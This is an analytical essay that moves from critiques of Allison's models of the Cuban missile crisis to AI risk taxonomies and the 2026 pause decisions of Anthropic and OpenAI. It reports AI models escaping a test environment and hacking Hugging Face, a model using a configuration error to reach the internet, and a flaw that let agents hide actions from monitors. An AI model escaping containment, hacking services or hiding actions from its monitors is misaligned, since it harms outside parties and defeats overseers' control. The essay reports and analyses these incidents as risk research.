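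### Can a president control the bureaucracy?

Stephen Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important? (Or Allison Wonderland)* (1972) made an early objection. It argued that presidents have much more control than Allison suggested, because they appoint the heads of agencies, decide whom to listen to, and can step in when they care enough. On this view, agencies make policy mainly where the president pays little attention, and what he pays attention to reflects his values. Krasner also worried that blaming bureaucracies would let leaders escape responsibility and so make elections rather pointless.

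Much of the missile crisis fits Krasner's view. Kennedy assembled the ExCom, the advisers closest to him won, and the Joint Chiefs lost. But even when Kennedy was paying close attention, and called in Air Force experts on 21 October to ask again about a surgical strike, the general in charge of tactical air forces told him it could be no more than 90% effective, which Allison says was false. To discover the mistake, Kennedy would have had to ask what the manuals meant by "mobile", and he had no obvious reason to do so.

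Presidents therefore seem to have more control over the final choice than over the information behind it or how others carry it out. Krasner's point about responsibility is a good reason to judge leaders partly by how well they question their experts, but it isn't evidence of how much control they have.

### What do the models assume?

In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) praised Allison for making his explanations explicit but thought the models needed substantial reformulation. They complained that the assumptions are often unclear, that many hypotheses don't follow from them, and that several key propositions in Model II are logically wrong. They found Model I too simple and Model III in some ways too complex. They also said Allison misinterpreted parts of the research he drew on.

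To pin the models down, they sorted possible models of policymaking by three questions:

- Is there one decision-maker, or are there many with the same goals, or many with conflicting goals?
- Are the decision-makers perfectly or imperfectly rational?
- Do they have complete or incomplete information?

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of model. Model I mostly assumes one perfectly rational actor with complete information. Such an actor could never be surprised, so the model is an odd choice for a crisis that began with a surprise. Allison gave too little attention to a more plausible alternative, a rational government with incomplete information.

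Models II and III are harder to classify. Bendor and Hammond found that both could belong to the same class, in which many imperfectly rational actors have conflicting goals and incomplete information. If so, Allison may not have had three separate models to compare.

The scheme also includes cases that Allison's three models leave out. Perfectly rational people with the same goal can still fail to coordinate because each knows only part of the situation. The September intelligence estimate might be an example. The clues were in different places, and an analyst could explain much of the failure without mentioning rivalry or rigid habits. The later dispute over pilots is better evidence of conflicting goals.

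Allison could reply that he never claimed to have finished theories. He called the three accounts exercises in generating hypotheses rather than testing them. This is a fair defence of using the models to look for evidence, but it is less convincing for judging which model best explains the blockade, which requires knowing what each one rules out.

In 1972 Allison and Morton Halperin merged Models II and III into one. Bendor and Hammond thought this was probably a mistake, because combining theories before clarifying their assumptions can produce inconsistent claims. The 1999 edition of the book, written with Philip Zelikow, kept three models but renamed the second. Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition still did not explain the crisis and left some of the original conceptual problems unresolved.

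### Is this a theory of the firm or of the market?

Allison has a good defence if Waltz's comparison of bureaucratic politics with a theory of the firm is read as a criticism of his work. In a footnote, Allison explicitly excludes explanations based mainly on the international system. His three models all explain what one government does, so they are more like three theories of the same firm.

But Allison contributed to the confusion. In his conclusion, he says that Model I concentrates on "market factors", meaning the pressures and incentives of an international strategic marketplace, while Models II and III concentrate on the machinery inside the government. This makes Model I sound like a theory of the market, so a reader could wrongly conclude that evidence of bargaining in Washington counts against a theory like Waltz's.

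Waltz also said that economists get along quite well with separate theories of firms and markets. Ray found the relationship between the two theories less settled. The traditional theory treats a firm as a black box in which everybody does what they are told. Some economists became dissatisfied with this and developed principal-agent theory, which studies how incentives inside a firm affect what it does. If firms with different internal incentives respond differently to the same price, an economist studying the market may need to know about those incentives too.

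Waltz was still right that studying what happens inside states doesn't produce a theory of the international system. On 24 October, 18 Soviet cargo ships heading for the blockade stopped. Explaining that requires an account of decisions in Moscow as well as in the ExCom, and even good accounts of both governments would be incomplete without an explanation of how each responded to the other.

### How the levels interact

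Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, reports that by the early 2000s scholars of war had stopped asking which level has the greatest effect and had begun to build theories that include several levels and to study how their variables interact. Two causes interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The table uses invented figures for the chance that a crisis leads to war.

| | Firm civilian control of the military | Weak civilian control |
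|---|---|---|
| Cautious leader | 10% | 20% |
| Impulsive leader | 20% | 60% |

An impulsive leader adds 10 percentage points to the risk under firm control and 40 under weak control. There is therefore no single answer to whether leaders or institutions matter more. Adding the two separate 10-point effects to the starting risk would give 30%, half the true figure for an impulsive leader under weak control.

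The table shows that the two levels interact but does not show how. A researcher would still need a premise that links them, perhaps that under firm control a minister can delay an impulsive order until the leader calms down. She could test this by looking for orders that ministers delayed and leaders later withdrew.

Adding levels increases the number of possible links between them. Singer's two levels have one possible link, Jervis's four have six, and Rosenau's five sets of variables have ten. Most studies don't need every link, but a researcher has to justify at least one more for each extra level she uses.

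Jervis suggested that different levels may matter at different stages of a decision. In the missile crisis, domestic politics helped make the missiles an issue Kennedy couldn't ignore. Organisations supplied the options, Kennedy and his advisers chose one, and the Navy carried it out in its own way. To connect these stages, a historian has to show how election pressure ruled out doing nothing, how the Air Force's estimate changed the president's mind, and how far the Navy's ships departed from his order. She may find good evidence for the first two and very little for the third.

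## Accident, misuse and structure as AI risk categories

Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticize most discussion of AI risk for focusing on the last step before the harm. People investigating an accident look for a system that behaved in a way nobody intended, while those investigating misuse look for a person who used the system badly. Their remedies tend to apply at that last step too, and include ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the people responsible. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the chain of causes is often much longer, which would give policymakers many more places to intervene.

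They therefore want analysts to add a structural perspective to the other two, asking how a technology changes the circumstances in which people make decisions. For example, a technology might make defensive moves look like attacks, or make a competition look winner-take-all. They take the word "structural" from the social scientists' contrast between structure and agency. Their argument resembles older ones in international relations partly because Dafoe had earlier worked on the liberal peace, the field that includes research on democracy and war.

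The perspectives differ on the one-actor counterfactual, meaning what would happen if one person behaved differently. A more careful engineer or a better-motivated user could make an accident or a case of misuse much less likely, but the structural perspective rests on the assumption that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk.

### Incentives in two directions

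Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate AI's effect on structure from structure's effect on AI. They give several examples of the first. AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by making submarines easier to track. It could help cyber attackers more than defenders, which would give states more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis begins. In the economy, it could favour big companies, make it more attractive to replace workers with machines, or make personal data easier to collect and sell. These effects could do harm without any malfunction or obvious misuse, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe allow that malice might still play a part.

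In the other direction, existing pressures make AI systems more dangerous. Some of the resulting harms look at first like plain accidents. Commercial and career pressures, for example, were behind Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also cite Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious risk of accidents. He thought the United States would build them only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed.

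Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change these pressures for everybody at once, though regulators often lack money and expertise. No authority can do this between countries, which is the anarchy of Waltz's third image. The shared norms that Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend would therefore require countries to agree on what the problem is and what conduct is acceptable, and to have ways to detect and punish violations. Countries have sometimes managed this, as with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer.

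The label "structural risk" is awkward because it doesn't show which of the two directions an author means. When competition leads a company to cut its testing, structure is the cause. When AI makes deterrence less stable, AI changes the structure, and that change then has effects of its own.

### What the labels sort by

The next table asks the same two questions about these categories as about the causes of the First World War.

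| Category | What makes a case belong | What it helps explain | Scale of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | A system behaves in a way nobody intended | A harmful event | One system and the people who built it |
| Misuse | Somebody uses AI unethically | A harmful event | Anything from one person to a government |
| Structure's effect on AI | Incentives push people towards risky decisions about AI | Those decisions, and the events that follow | Anything from one company to the international system |
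| AI's effect on structure | AI changes the incentives people face | How likely a kind of harm is among many actors | A technology that many actors have or fear |

The categories sort by behaviour, motive and incentives, so one incident can belong to several. More surprisingly, the last column shows that misuse and structural risks each occur at very different scales. Misuse includes both a teenager cloning a classmate's voice and a government using face recognition to persecute a minority. Structural risks include both the career worries of a few engineers and the rivalry between great powers. Only accidents have a fairly fixed scale. The list's loose resemblance to Waltz's three images therefore mostly disappears. The list may have other faults, but it doesn't assign each category to a different level.

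The entries can explain the same thing, at least in the first three rows. One example is the company that rushed its safety testing and released a model that a criminal used to break into a hospital's records. Suppose a release has a 20% chance of containing the fault after rushed testing and 5% after careful testing, and criminals exploit half of all such faults. The chance of a break-in is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% if competition makes the company rush, and 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% if it doesn't.

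The fault, the criminal and the competition operate at different scales, but all three affect the same hospital's risk. An analyst can put them in one model without translating between levels because that risk is the only thing she is explaining.

### The skier and the slope

The structural perspective can also be read as an answer to a different question. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, and suggest that asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow off. A skier may explain why an avalanche happened at a particular moment, while the slope explains why avalanches happen there most winters.

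Suppose 50 skiers cross the slope in a season, each with an independent 5% chance of setting off an avalanche. The chance of at least one avalanche is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92.3%. Keeping one skier at home lowers it to 91.9%, while making the slope gentler, so that each skier has only a 0.5% chance of setting off an avalanche, lowers it to 22.2%. A particular avalanche still wouldn't have happened when it did without the skier who set it off, which might matter to a court, but someone deciding where to put the ski run would care much more about the slope.

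On this reading, a "structural" perspective explains the level of risk across many actors instead of a single event. The text partly supports this reading, since its counterfactual is about "the level of risk". But Zwetsloot and Dafoe also write that changing one agent could reduce "the chances of harm" in accident and misuse cases, so they could reply that every perspective explains a probability. That is fair, but the probability that one engineer's car hits someone is different from the probability that any car does. To get from the first to the second, an analyst needs to know how many cars there are and whether they affect each other.

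This is the kind of translation Singer asked for, and for the skiers it takes one line of arithmetic. It is harder for AI developers because they watch each other, so the race models drop the assumption that developers act independently.

The avalanche example also shows that the one-actor counterfactual is a matter of degree. With two skiers, the chance of an avalanche is 9.75%, and it falls to 5% if one stays home. The number of leading AI developers is closer to two than to 50, so it isn't obvious that changing one of them would leave the risk basically the same.

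The counterfactual doesn't always agree with the definition in terms of incentives either. If the police arrest one of a thousand phishing gangs, people will receive about as many phishing messages as before. Phishing therefore counts as structural under the counterfactual, even though it is a standard example of misuse. Conversely, suppose two companies are racing and each cuts its testing only because of the other. If one gives up, the other no longer has a reason to cut testing. The danger came entirely from incentives, but changing one actor removed it.

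It seems better to define "structural" by incentives, because that definition doesn't depend on the number of actors. The counterfactual is more useful as a question about any risk, including phishing, because a policymaker can use the answer to judge whether dealing with actors one at a time will achieve much.

### What share of the risk is structural?

The post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure "first and foremost" as a perspective rather than a fixed list of risks. It defines structural factors as incentives that make even competent and well-intentioned actors more likely to do harmful things. Since an analyst can look for such incentives behind any risk, the post argues that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, or how much to prioritize reducing "structural risk".

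It suggests asking instead how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much shaping people's incentives would reduce that risk compared with doing something else. Both questions have answers in the hospital example. Removing the competition would cut the risk from 10% to 2.5%, a 75% reduction. Removing every such fault would cut it by 100%, and so would removing every criminal. These reductions can add up to 275% because each answers a separate question and isn't a share of a whole.

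The post's claim is slightly too strong, because it is meaningful to ask what proportion of the risk would disappear without competitive pressure. In the example, the answer is 75%, but that does not mean accidents and misuse can account for only the other 25%.

The post also accepts that it can be useful to talk about risks that arise mostly from structural factors. Some of its examples involve neither malice nor incompetence. In one, competent people gradually hand control to increasingly advanced AI systems because they can't otherwise stay economically or militarily competitive. Neither "accident" nor "misuse" fits this well, so there is some reason to keep "structural" as a category. According to a footnote, anyone who uses the category this way should say so, and its boundaries will be vague.

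One of the writers of *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* was later less keen on the whole idea, saying in reply to a comment that it mostly introduces confusing abstraction. The reply argued that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that it is unclear what it would mean for a case to be "mostly" about incentives and therefore structural. This seems right about labels for whole incidents, but explaining an event still needs to be separated from explaining a level of risk, however the causes mix.

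### The quarrel over accident and misuse

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objects more strongly to dividing AI existential risk, or x-risk, into the two older categories of accident and misuse. He expects people to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, because much of the harm will fall on others. If a disaster follows, calling it an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better. Calling it misuse suggests that someone set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. Krueger thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

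Krueger also writes that the "large majority" of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. In his next point he recommends *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* as a good primer, although it says that such proportions make no sense. The two claims are compatible if he means that incentives contribute to most of the risk, but in that sense accidents might also contribute to most of it.

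Several people replied that "accident" doesn't excuse anybody. John Wentworth said he associates the word with painfully obvious risks that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounds more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or company was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but answered that talk of accidents makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

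The examples show that people can blame someone for an accident, but they don't show how most readers understand the word "accident". Steven Byrnes wondered how much of the argument was about connotations and how much was a real disagreement about how a catastrophe would happen.

Byrnes also gave a reason to keep distinguishing AI risks by intent. An AGI might kill everyone even though the people who switched it on didn't want that, or it might do so because they did. He found that newcomers strongly tend to assume that anyone who talks about AI catastrophe means the second, even after he has told them many times that he means the first. They can't understand the case for research on controlling AI systems until they see the difference.

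Rob Bensinger agrees that the underlying concepts are natural, even if the words aren't ideal. His test is whether the developers intended the bad outcome. If a developer tries to become a dictator but can't control the AI he builds, Bensinger counts the result as an accident, because the developer's wishes make no difference to what happens.

Krueger asked whether "intended" means that people sought an outcome or merely that they could have predicted it. He told Byrnes that a known side effect isn't an accident. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five grades from the law that would help here:

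- Intent, where someone seeks the harm.
- Oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect.
- Recklessness, where there is a known chance of harm.
- Negligence, where someone should have known about that chance.
- Accident, where nobody could have expected them to know.

Most of the cases that worry Krueger fall in the middle three, which a choice between accident and misuse leaves out. Bensinger saw a practical problem with talking about recklessness. Researchers who don't feel reckless may conclude that the warning is about someone else, and the discussion may shift from the AI to the developers' psychology.

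Byrnes himself supplied the best counterexample to dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse. In his scenario, two countries at war each tell an AGI to help them win, both systems do what the generals want, and together they kill everyone. He wouldn't call that an accident or misuse, and he agreed with Krueger that the two categories are a poor dichotomy for existential risk.

The example separates whether the AI behaved as its operators wanted from whether they wanted the outcome. A terrorist whose AI obeys him wanted both the behavior and the outcome, while a developer whose AI runs out of control wanted neither. The generals' AI behaved as they wanted, but they didn't want the outcome. Making AI systems more obedient would therefore help the developer but not the generals. David Johnston made a similar point in the comments, writing that a solution to the alignment problem (getting AI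 systems to do what people want) seems to address accident risk but not structural risk.

Anyone who classifies AI risks by intent also has to say whose intent counts. "The people who switched it on" is a clear enough answer for a single AGI with one team behind it, but much less clear for a model with millions of users, where a fraudster may intend harm that the developer tried to prevent.

Byrnes and Bensinger have a good case for asking about intent when the aim is to decide what an engineer should fix. But we learn little from the answer about how much incentives matter, because a race could lead to an uncontrollable AI or, equally, to the early release of a model that terrorists then use.

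### Anthropic makes its pauses conditional

In 2026 two companies faced the question that the one-actor counterfactual raises. One was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Earlier versions of its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep the risks from its own models at an acceptable level. Anthropic replaced that policy in February.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a structural reason for the change. The overall risk depends on many developers, so if one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. Anthropic says this situation hasn't yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It now promises to delay a highly capable model (roughly, one that could do two years of recent AI progress in one year) until it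 has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all competitors with models that capable have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The company also had reasons for the revision that have little to do with competitors. Anthropic (2026) said that tests often can't establish whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, and that the strictest security standard would probably require help from national security agencies.

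The change may be smaller than it looks. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its protections if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. They think the collective action problem is real, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

Whether one developer pausing alone would help depends partly on how the developers' risks combine. Suppose again that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, for a total of about 9.6%. If one stops and the others carry on as before, the total falls to about 7.8%. The total would stay the same only if the risk from each of the other four rose by a quarter, to about 2.5%. For the world to become less safe, as Anthropic fears it could, their risks would have to rise even more.

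The arithmetic changes if only the first developer to build some very powerful system matters. Suppose a careful developer with a 1% chance of disaster and a careless one with a 5% chance are equally likely to get there first. The overall risk is 3%, and it rises to 5% if the careful one drops out. This supports Anthropic's position much better, but only if the company would be more careful than whoever replaced it, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that.

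The new policy does require the company to keep the two kinds of claim apart. Its regular risk reports must assess the absolute risk from its models, even if those models add little to the industry's total. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers would pose anyway, the board and a trust involved in the company's governance must both approve the report.

A pause could also change what other developers do, which might matter more than its direct effect. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted others to act. They also worry that other companies will treat the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. If either effect is large, one actor's decision changes the total risk even if its own systems contribute little to it.

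A policy document is good evidence of how Anthropic sees its incentives and what it is willing to promise in public, but it can't show how large these effects are.

### OpenAI pauses on its own

OpenAI stopped some of its work that summer. In July its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason, and contrasted it with Anthropic's decision in February.

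In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, citing the July incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of OpenAI's cybersecurity scale. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August.

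In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic version of the structural argument, in which competition prevents a company from slowing down at all. But they were short and partial, and we can't tell from the dates alone whether competition kept them short or the repairs needed no more time.

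OpenAI's remedies were mostly the kind that the accident perspective recommends. In August the company improved its monitoring and the isolation of its training systems. During the September pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and fixed the weaknesses they found. These changes by one developer probably made its own systems less likely to cause another such incident, even if they made little difference to the risk from the industry as a whole.

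Some of the benefit may have reached people outside OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the tests revealed a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool used in popular web software. Attackers could have exploited it to run their own code on other people's systems. Corrected versions of Brotli have since been released, which protect those users too.

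The same article gives a reason to be cautious about the repairs. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

Even if everything worked, the effect on total risk would be too small to detect by counting disasters. Suppose OpenAI is one of the five developers, each with a 2% risk over a year, and that its risk falls to zero during the 25 days of the two main pauses. The total annual risk would fall from about 9.6% to 9.5%. If the repairs also halved OpenAI's risk over the whole year, the total would fall to about 8.7%. The lasting repairs would therefore matter far more than the lost training time.

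To judge how the pause affected total risk, researchers would need to know what other developers did during those weeks and what they would have done otherwise. If a rival rushed a release to win OpenAI's customers, the pause might have increased the total risk. If a rival disconnected its own training systems from the internet after reading about the escaped agents, the pause and the disclosures around it would deserve some of the credit.

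## Later AI risk taxonomies and how they handle levels

The labels accident, misuse and structure don't show the scale at which a risk arises. Later writers have tried longer lists, a decision tree, separate axes and diagrams of causal pathways. To see whether any of these handles levels better, we can ask what each scheme sorts by, what scale the causes in each class operate at, whether all the classes explain the same thing, and whether one risk can fit two classes.

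### A class for each kind of cause

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), one of the earlier lists, traces AI catastrophes to four sources. It sorts them by proximate cause, meaning the cause closest to the harm.

| Source of risk | Type of cause | Example | Usual scale of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use AI to create a deadly pathogen | A person or group |
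| AI race | Environmental or structural | Rivals rush to let AI systems make decisions | Several companies or states |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | Poor safety practices lead to a catastrophic accident | One organisation |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | A system's goals drift away from what people wanted | One AI system |

This list comes closer than most to giving each level its own class. It has an organisational class, which the division into accident, misuse and structure lacked. That class resembles the level Allison used when he explained the Navy's conduct of the blockade by its routines. All four classes explain the same outcome, an AI catastrophe, so an analyst can combine them in one account without translating between levels.

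The word "proximate" is the weak point, because a race usually does harm by leading companies to do something else, such as skipping an audit or releasing a system they can't control. If a rushed audit misses a dangerous fault, the resulting accident belongs under both the race and organisational risks. A list of the causes of car crashes would have the same problem if it included skidding, poor visibility and bad weather. Drivers should know about all three, but bad weather causes crashes mostly through the other two.

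One scenario in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* does require treating the AI race as a separate class of risk. In this scenario, competitors keep giving AI systems more decision-making power until people have lost control of their own affairs, which could happen without an accident at any one organisation.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks into three classes by who or what is mainly responsible: misuse by people, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human values), and systemic risks that emerge as AI becomes part of complex social systems. Rather than treating race dynamics as a class of risk, it puts them in a separate group of "risk amplifiers", which make all three classes more likely and more severe.

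This works well for competition. Suppose that without a race, the yearly chance of a serious misuse incident would be 2% and of a serious misalignment failure 3%, and that a race doubles both. An analyst can report the doubling without deciding how many incidents belong to a fourth class called "race".

Accidents, which Grey and Segerie also call an amplifier, are harder to treat as one. If a faulty AI forecast causes a power cut, the power cut is itself a harm, and it isn't clear what it amplifies. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that the three main classes overlap too. For example, a saboteur who corrupts a system's training so that the system pursues harmful goals both misuses it and makes it misaligned.

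Grey and Segerie also rate severity separately from cause. Their scale runs from individual and local harms, through recoverable catastrophes that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, to existential harms that do not allow recovery. The scale of a harm can be very different from the scale of its cause. For example, one person with an engineered virus might cause a global catastrophe, and a race between two great powers might only waste money.

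### What "systemic" means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts AI risks into three categories. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy.

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes systemic risks as broader societal harms that result from widespread deployment. "Systemic" here describes how many people feel the harm and how many systems are in use, whereas in international relations it refers to the whole system of states. The category also differs from structural risk, since its two entries don't include competition between AI developers, a standard example of structural risk.

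The European Union uses "systemic" differently again. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The international report places most of these under malicious use or malfunctions, and job losses, which it counts as a systemic risk, aren't on the EU's list. A developer who says a new model poses no systemic risk could therefore mean either of two almost unrelated things.

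In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) call this kind of confusion a "jingle-jangle fallacy", a term from psychology for using one name for different things or different names for the same thing. Their example is "privacy", which can mean that a model doesn't leak personal details from its training data or that a government doesn't spy on its citizens.

The international report's categories also cover different kinds of thing. A cyberattack is an event with identifiable victims, while unemployment is a condition of a whole economy. Researchers can't add the number of attacks in a year to a change in the unemployment rate, or assume that a finding about one worker holds for the whole labour market.

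Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day, and an AI tool raises each worker's output by 25%. If customers buy no more than before, the firm needs only 80 workers. If lower prices increase its sales by half, it needs 150 ÷ 1.25 = 120. A researcher testing the tool would find the same gain per worker in both cases. To predict employment, the researcher would also need to know how customers respond to the price and whether the firm's added sales were taken from its rivals.

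This is closer to the fault Singer described than anything in the four-part list. The categories can also overlap. If a political campaign secretly uses chatbots to steer voters who no longer check what chatbots tell them, the harm fits both manipulation, under malicious use, and loss of human autonomy, under systemic risks.

### A decision tree

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, avoid overlap by asking one question at a time. Their method comes from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start with the failure they want to avoid and divide the possible circumstances by a series of conditions. If the answers at each branch cover every possibility, so do the final classes. Critch and Russell start with societal-scale harm caused by AI.

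| Question | Class if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is a unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
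| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation |

If the answer to every question is yes, the harm is Type 6, state weaponisation.

Critch and Russell define the outcome they are explaining before they sort its causes, which the international report doesn't do. The outcome is still very broad, covering both human extinction and a rise in unemployment, but a fraud with one victim clearly doesn't belong in their tree unless similar frauds are widespread.

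They describe their criterion as accountability, but the tree combines several criteria: how many groups were responsible, what they expected, what they wanted and whom they worked for. Because the analyst stops at the first "no", each harm gets only one class, which can make the totals misleading.

Suppose analysts use the tree to sort 100 harms. In 40 of them, no single group was primarily accountable, so they are classified as Type 1, even though in 30 of those the companies involved foresaw the harm and carried on anyway. Of the other 60 harms, 15 are cases of wilful indifference, which is Type 4. The analysts would correctly report 15 cases of Type 4, although companies had knowingly accepted harm in 45.

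Only the first question has much to do with scale, and it separates one group from many rather than small groups from large ones. Types 2 to 4 can involve anything from a small research team to a national army, and Type 1 involves several creators of any size.

Critch and Russell's most detailed story about Type 1 is the "production web". Competing companies let software take over management, and the most automated ones succeed because they are faster and cheaper. These companies increasingly trade with each other, until together they can run mines, factories and transport without human involvement. Each pursues something like profit and market share. Nobody chose the result, but the companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen that people need.

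Critch and Russell also put the 2010 American "flash crash" in Type 1. Share-trading programs from many companies reacted to each other and wiped about a trillion dollars off the market within minutes, before prices recovered. Two risks can share a class in this tree and still need very different remedies. A brief trading halt would help in a crash like that but would do nothing about a production web that had grown for years.

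This is partly because the other types all depend on the intentions of an identifiable creator, so Critch and Russell needed a category for harms that don't have one. Including Type 1 makes the scheme exhaustive, but it also makes Type 1 somewhat of a catch-all.

No harm can belong to two types, but people may disagree about which type it belongs to. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, a team releases a free advice chatbot that becomes far more popular than expected, and groups of friends leave their jobs or colleges on its advice. Critch and Russell classify this as Type 2. If other programmers had modified the chatbot before it spread, someone could reasonably argue that no single group was primarily accountable and choose Type 1.

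The focus on creators also produces odd results for misuse. Suppose a company knows that criminals may misuse its model, spends heavily on safeguards, and still fails to stop a wave of fraud. Because the company expected a substantial risk but intended no harm, a literal reading of the questions classifies the case as wilful indifference. That seems unfair to the company, and the label leaves out the criminals' role.

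Asking questions in a fixed order therefore keeps the categories from overlapping, but they still mix criteria. Critch and Russell write that safety requires analysis "at many scales of organization simultaneously". An analyst who followed that advice would have to keep examining each harm after the decision tree had classified it.

### Separate axes

Slattery and colleagues classify AI risks by combinations of characteristics. They searched for existing classifications of AI risk, found 17,288 records, and used software to help choose which to screen. After reading 91 documents in full and following up later recommendations from experts, they had 74 documents and 1,725 descriptions of risks.

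They then adapted an existing scheme until it fitted these descriptions reasonably well. The result, their Causal Taxonomy, has three axes:

- Entity is whether a human or an AI system causes the risk.
- Intent is whether the risk is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each axis also has an "other" value, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The team could code 1,480 of the 1,725 descriptions, or 86%. Most of the rest either gave too little information or didn't describe a risk. One was little more than the heading "Governance - Regulation".

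Slattery and colleagues attributed 42% of the coded risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and classed 21% as "other" (the figures are rounded). Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. 62% of risks arose after deployment and 13% before it.

The 35% for intentional risks includes harms that someone expected but didn't want, as well as harms caused by malicious people. On this definition, a company that expects its data centres to pollute a river causes an intentional risk even if it would prefer clean water. Critch and Russell would call that wilful indifference, and Krueger would at least agree that it isn't an accident.

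We also can't tell from the overall shares how many risks have both of two characteristics. If 42% come from AI systems and 35% are unintentional, anywhere from zero to 35% could be both. To find out, we have to go back to the individual entries, just as war researchers had to go back from total disputes to the pairs of states involved.

None of the three axes records scale. "Human" covers a lone fraudster, a company and a government, and "AI" covers both a single chatbot and thousands of interacting trading programs. The entity axis also has an "other" value, which combines risks that arise from interaction between people and AI with risks whose source was unclear, so its 21% doesn't measure how often causes interact.

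A second scheme, the Domain Taxonomy, covers some of what the axes leave out. It has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues designed it to classify risks by their effects, but one subdomain, "competitive dynamics", is a cause of other harms on the list, because a race makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. The team also allows risks to span several domains, so this very thorough scheme is another mixed list.

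Adding scale to the taxonomy would require two more axes, one for the scale of the cause and one for the scale of whatever suffers the harm. With four values each (person, organisation, state and whole system), these axes would raise the number of combinations from 27 to 432 (27 × 4 × 4). The 1,480 coded risks would then average fewer than four per combination, and many combinations would probably be empty.

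A more basic problem is that each risk gets exactly one value on each axis. A faulty model, a criminal and a competitive race all contributed to the hospital break-in, each at a different scale. A coder would have to choose one of these causes, enter the break-in three times, or put it under "other". Separate axes work well when each item has one value for each property, as a book usually has one binding, but less well for events with several causes.

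### Drawing the links

Chin describes six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions, including intent, whether the AI succeeds or fails at its task, and whether causes form a simple chain or feed back on each other. Chin then uses pathway models for these risks, which show several causes of one outcome and the order in which they act.

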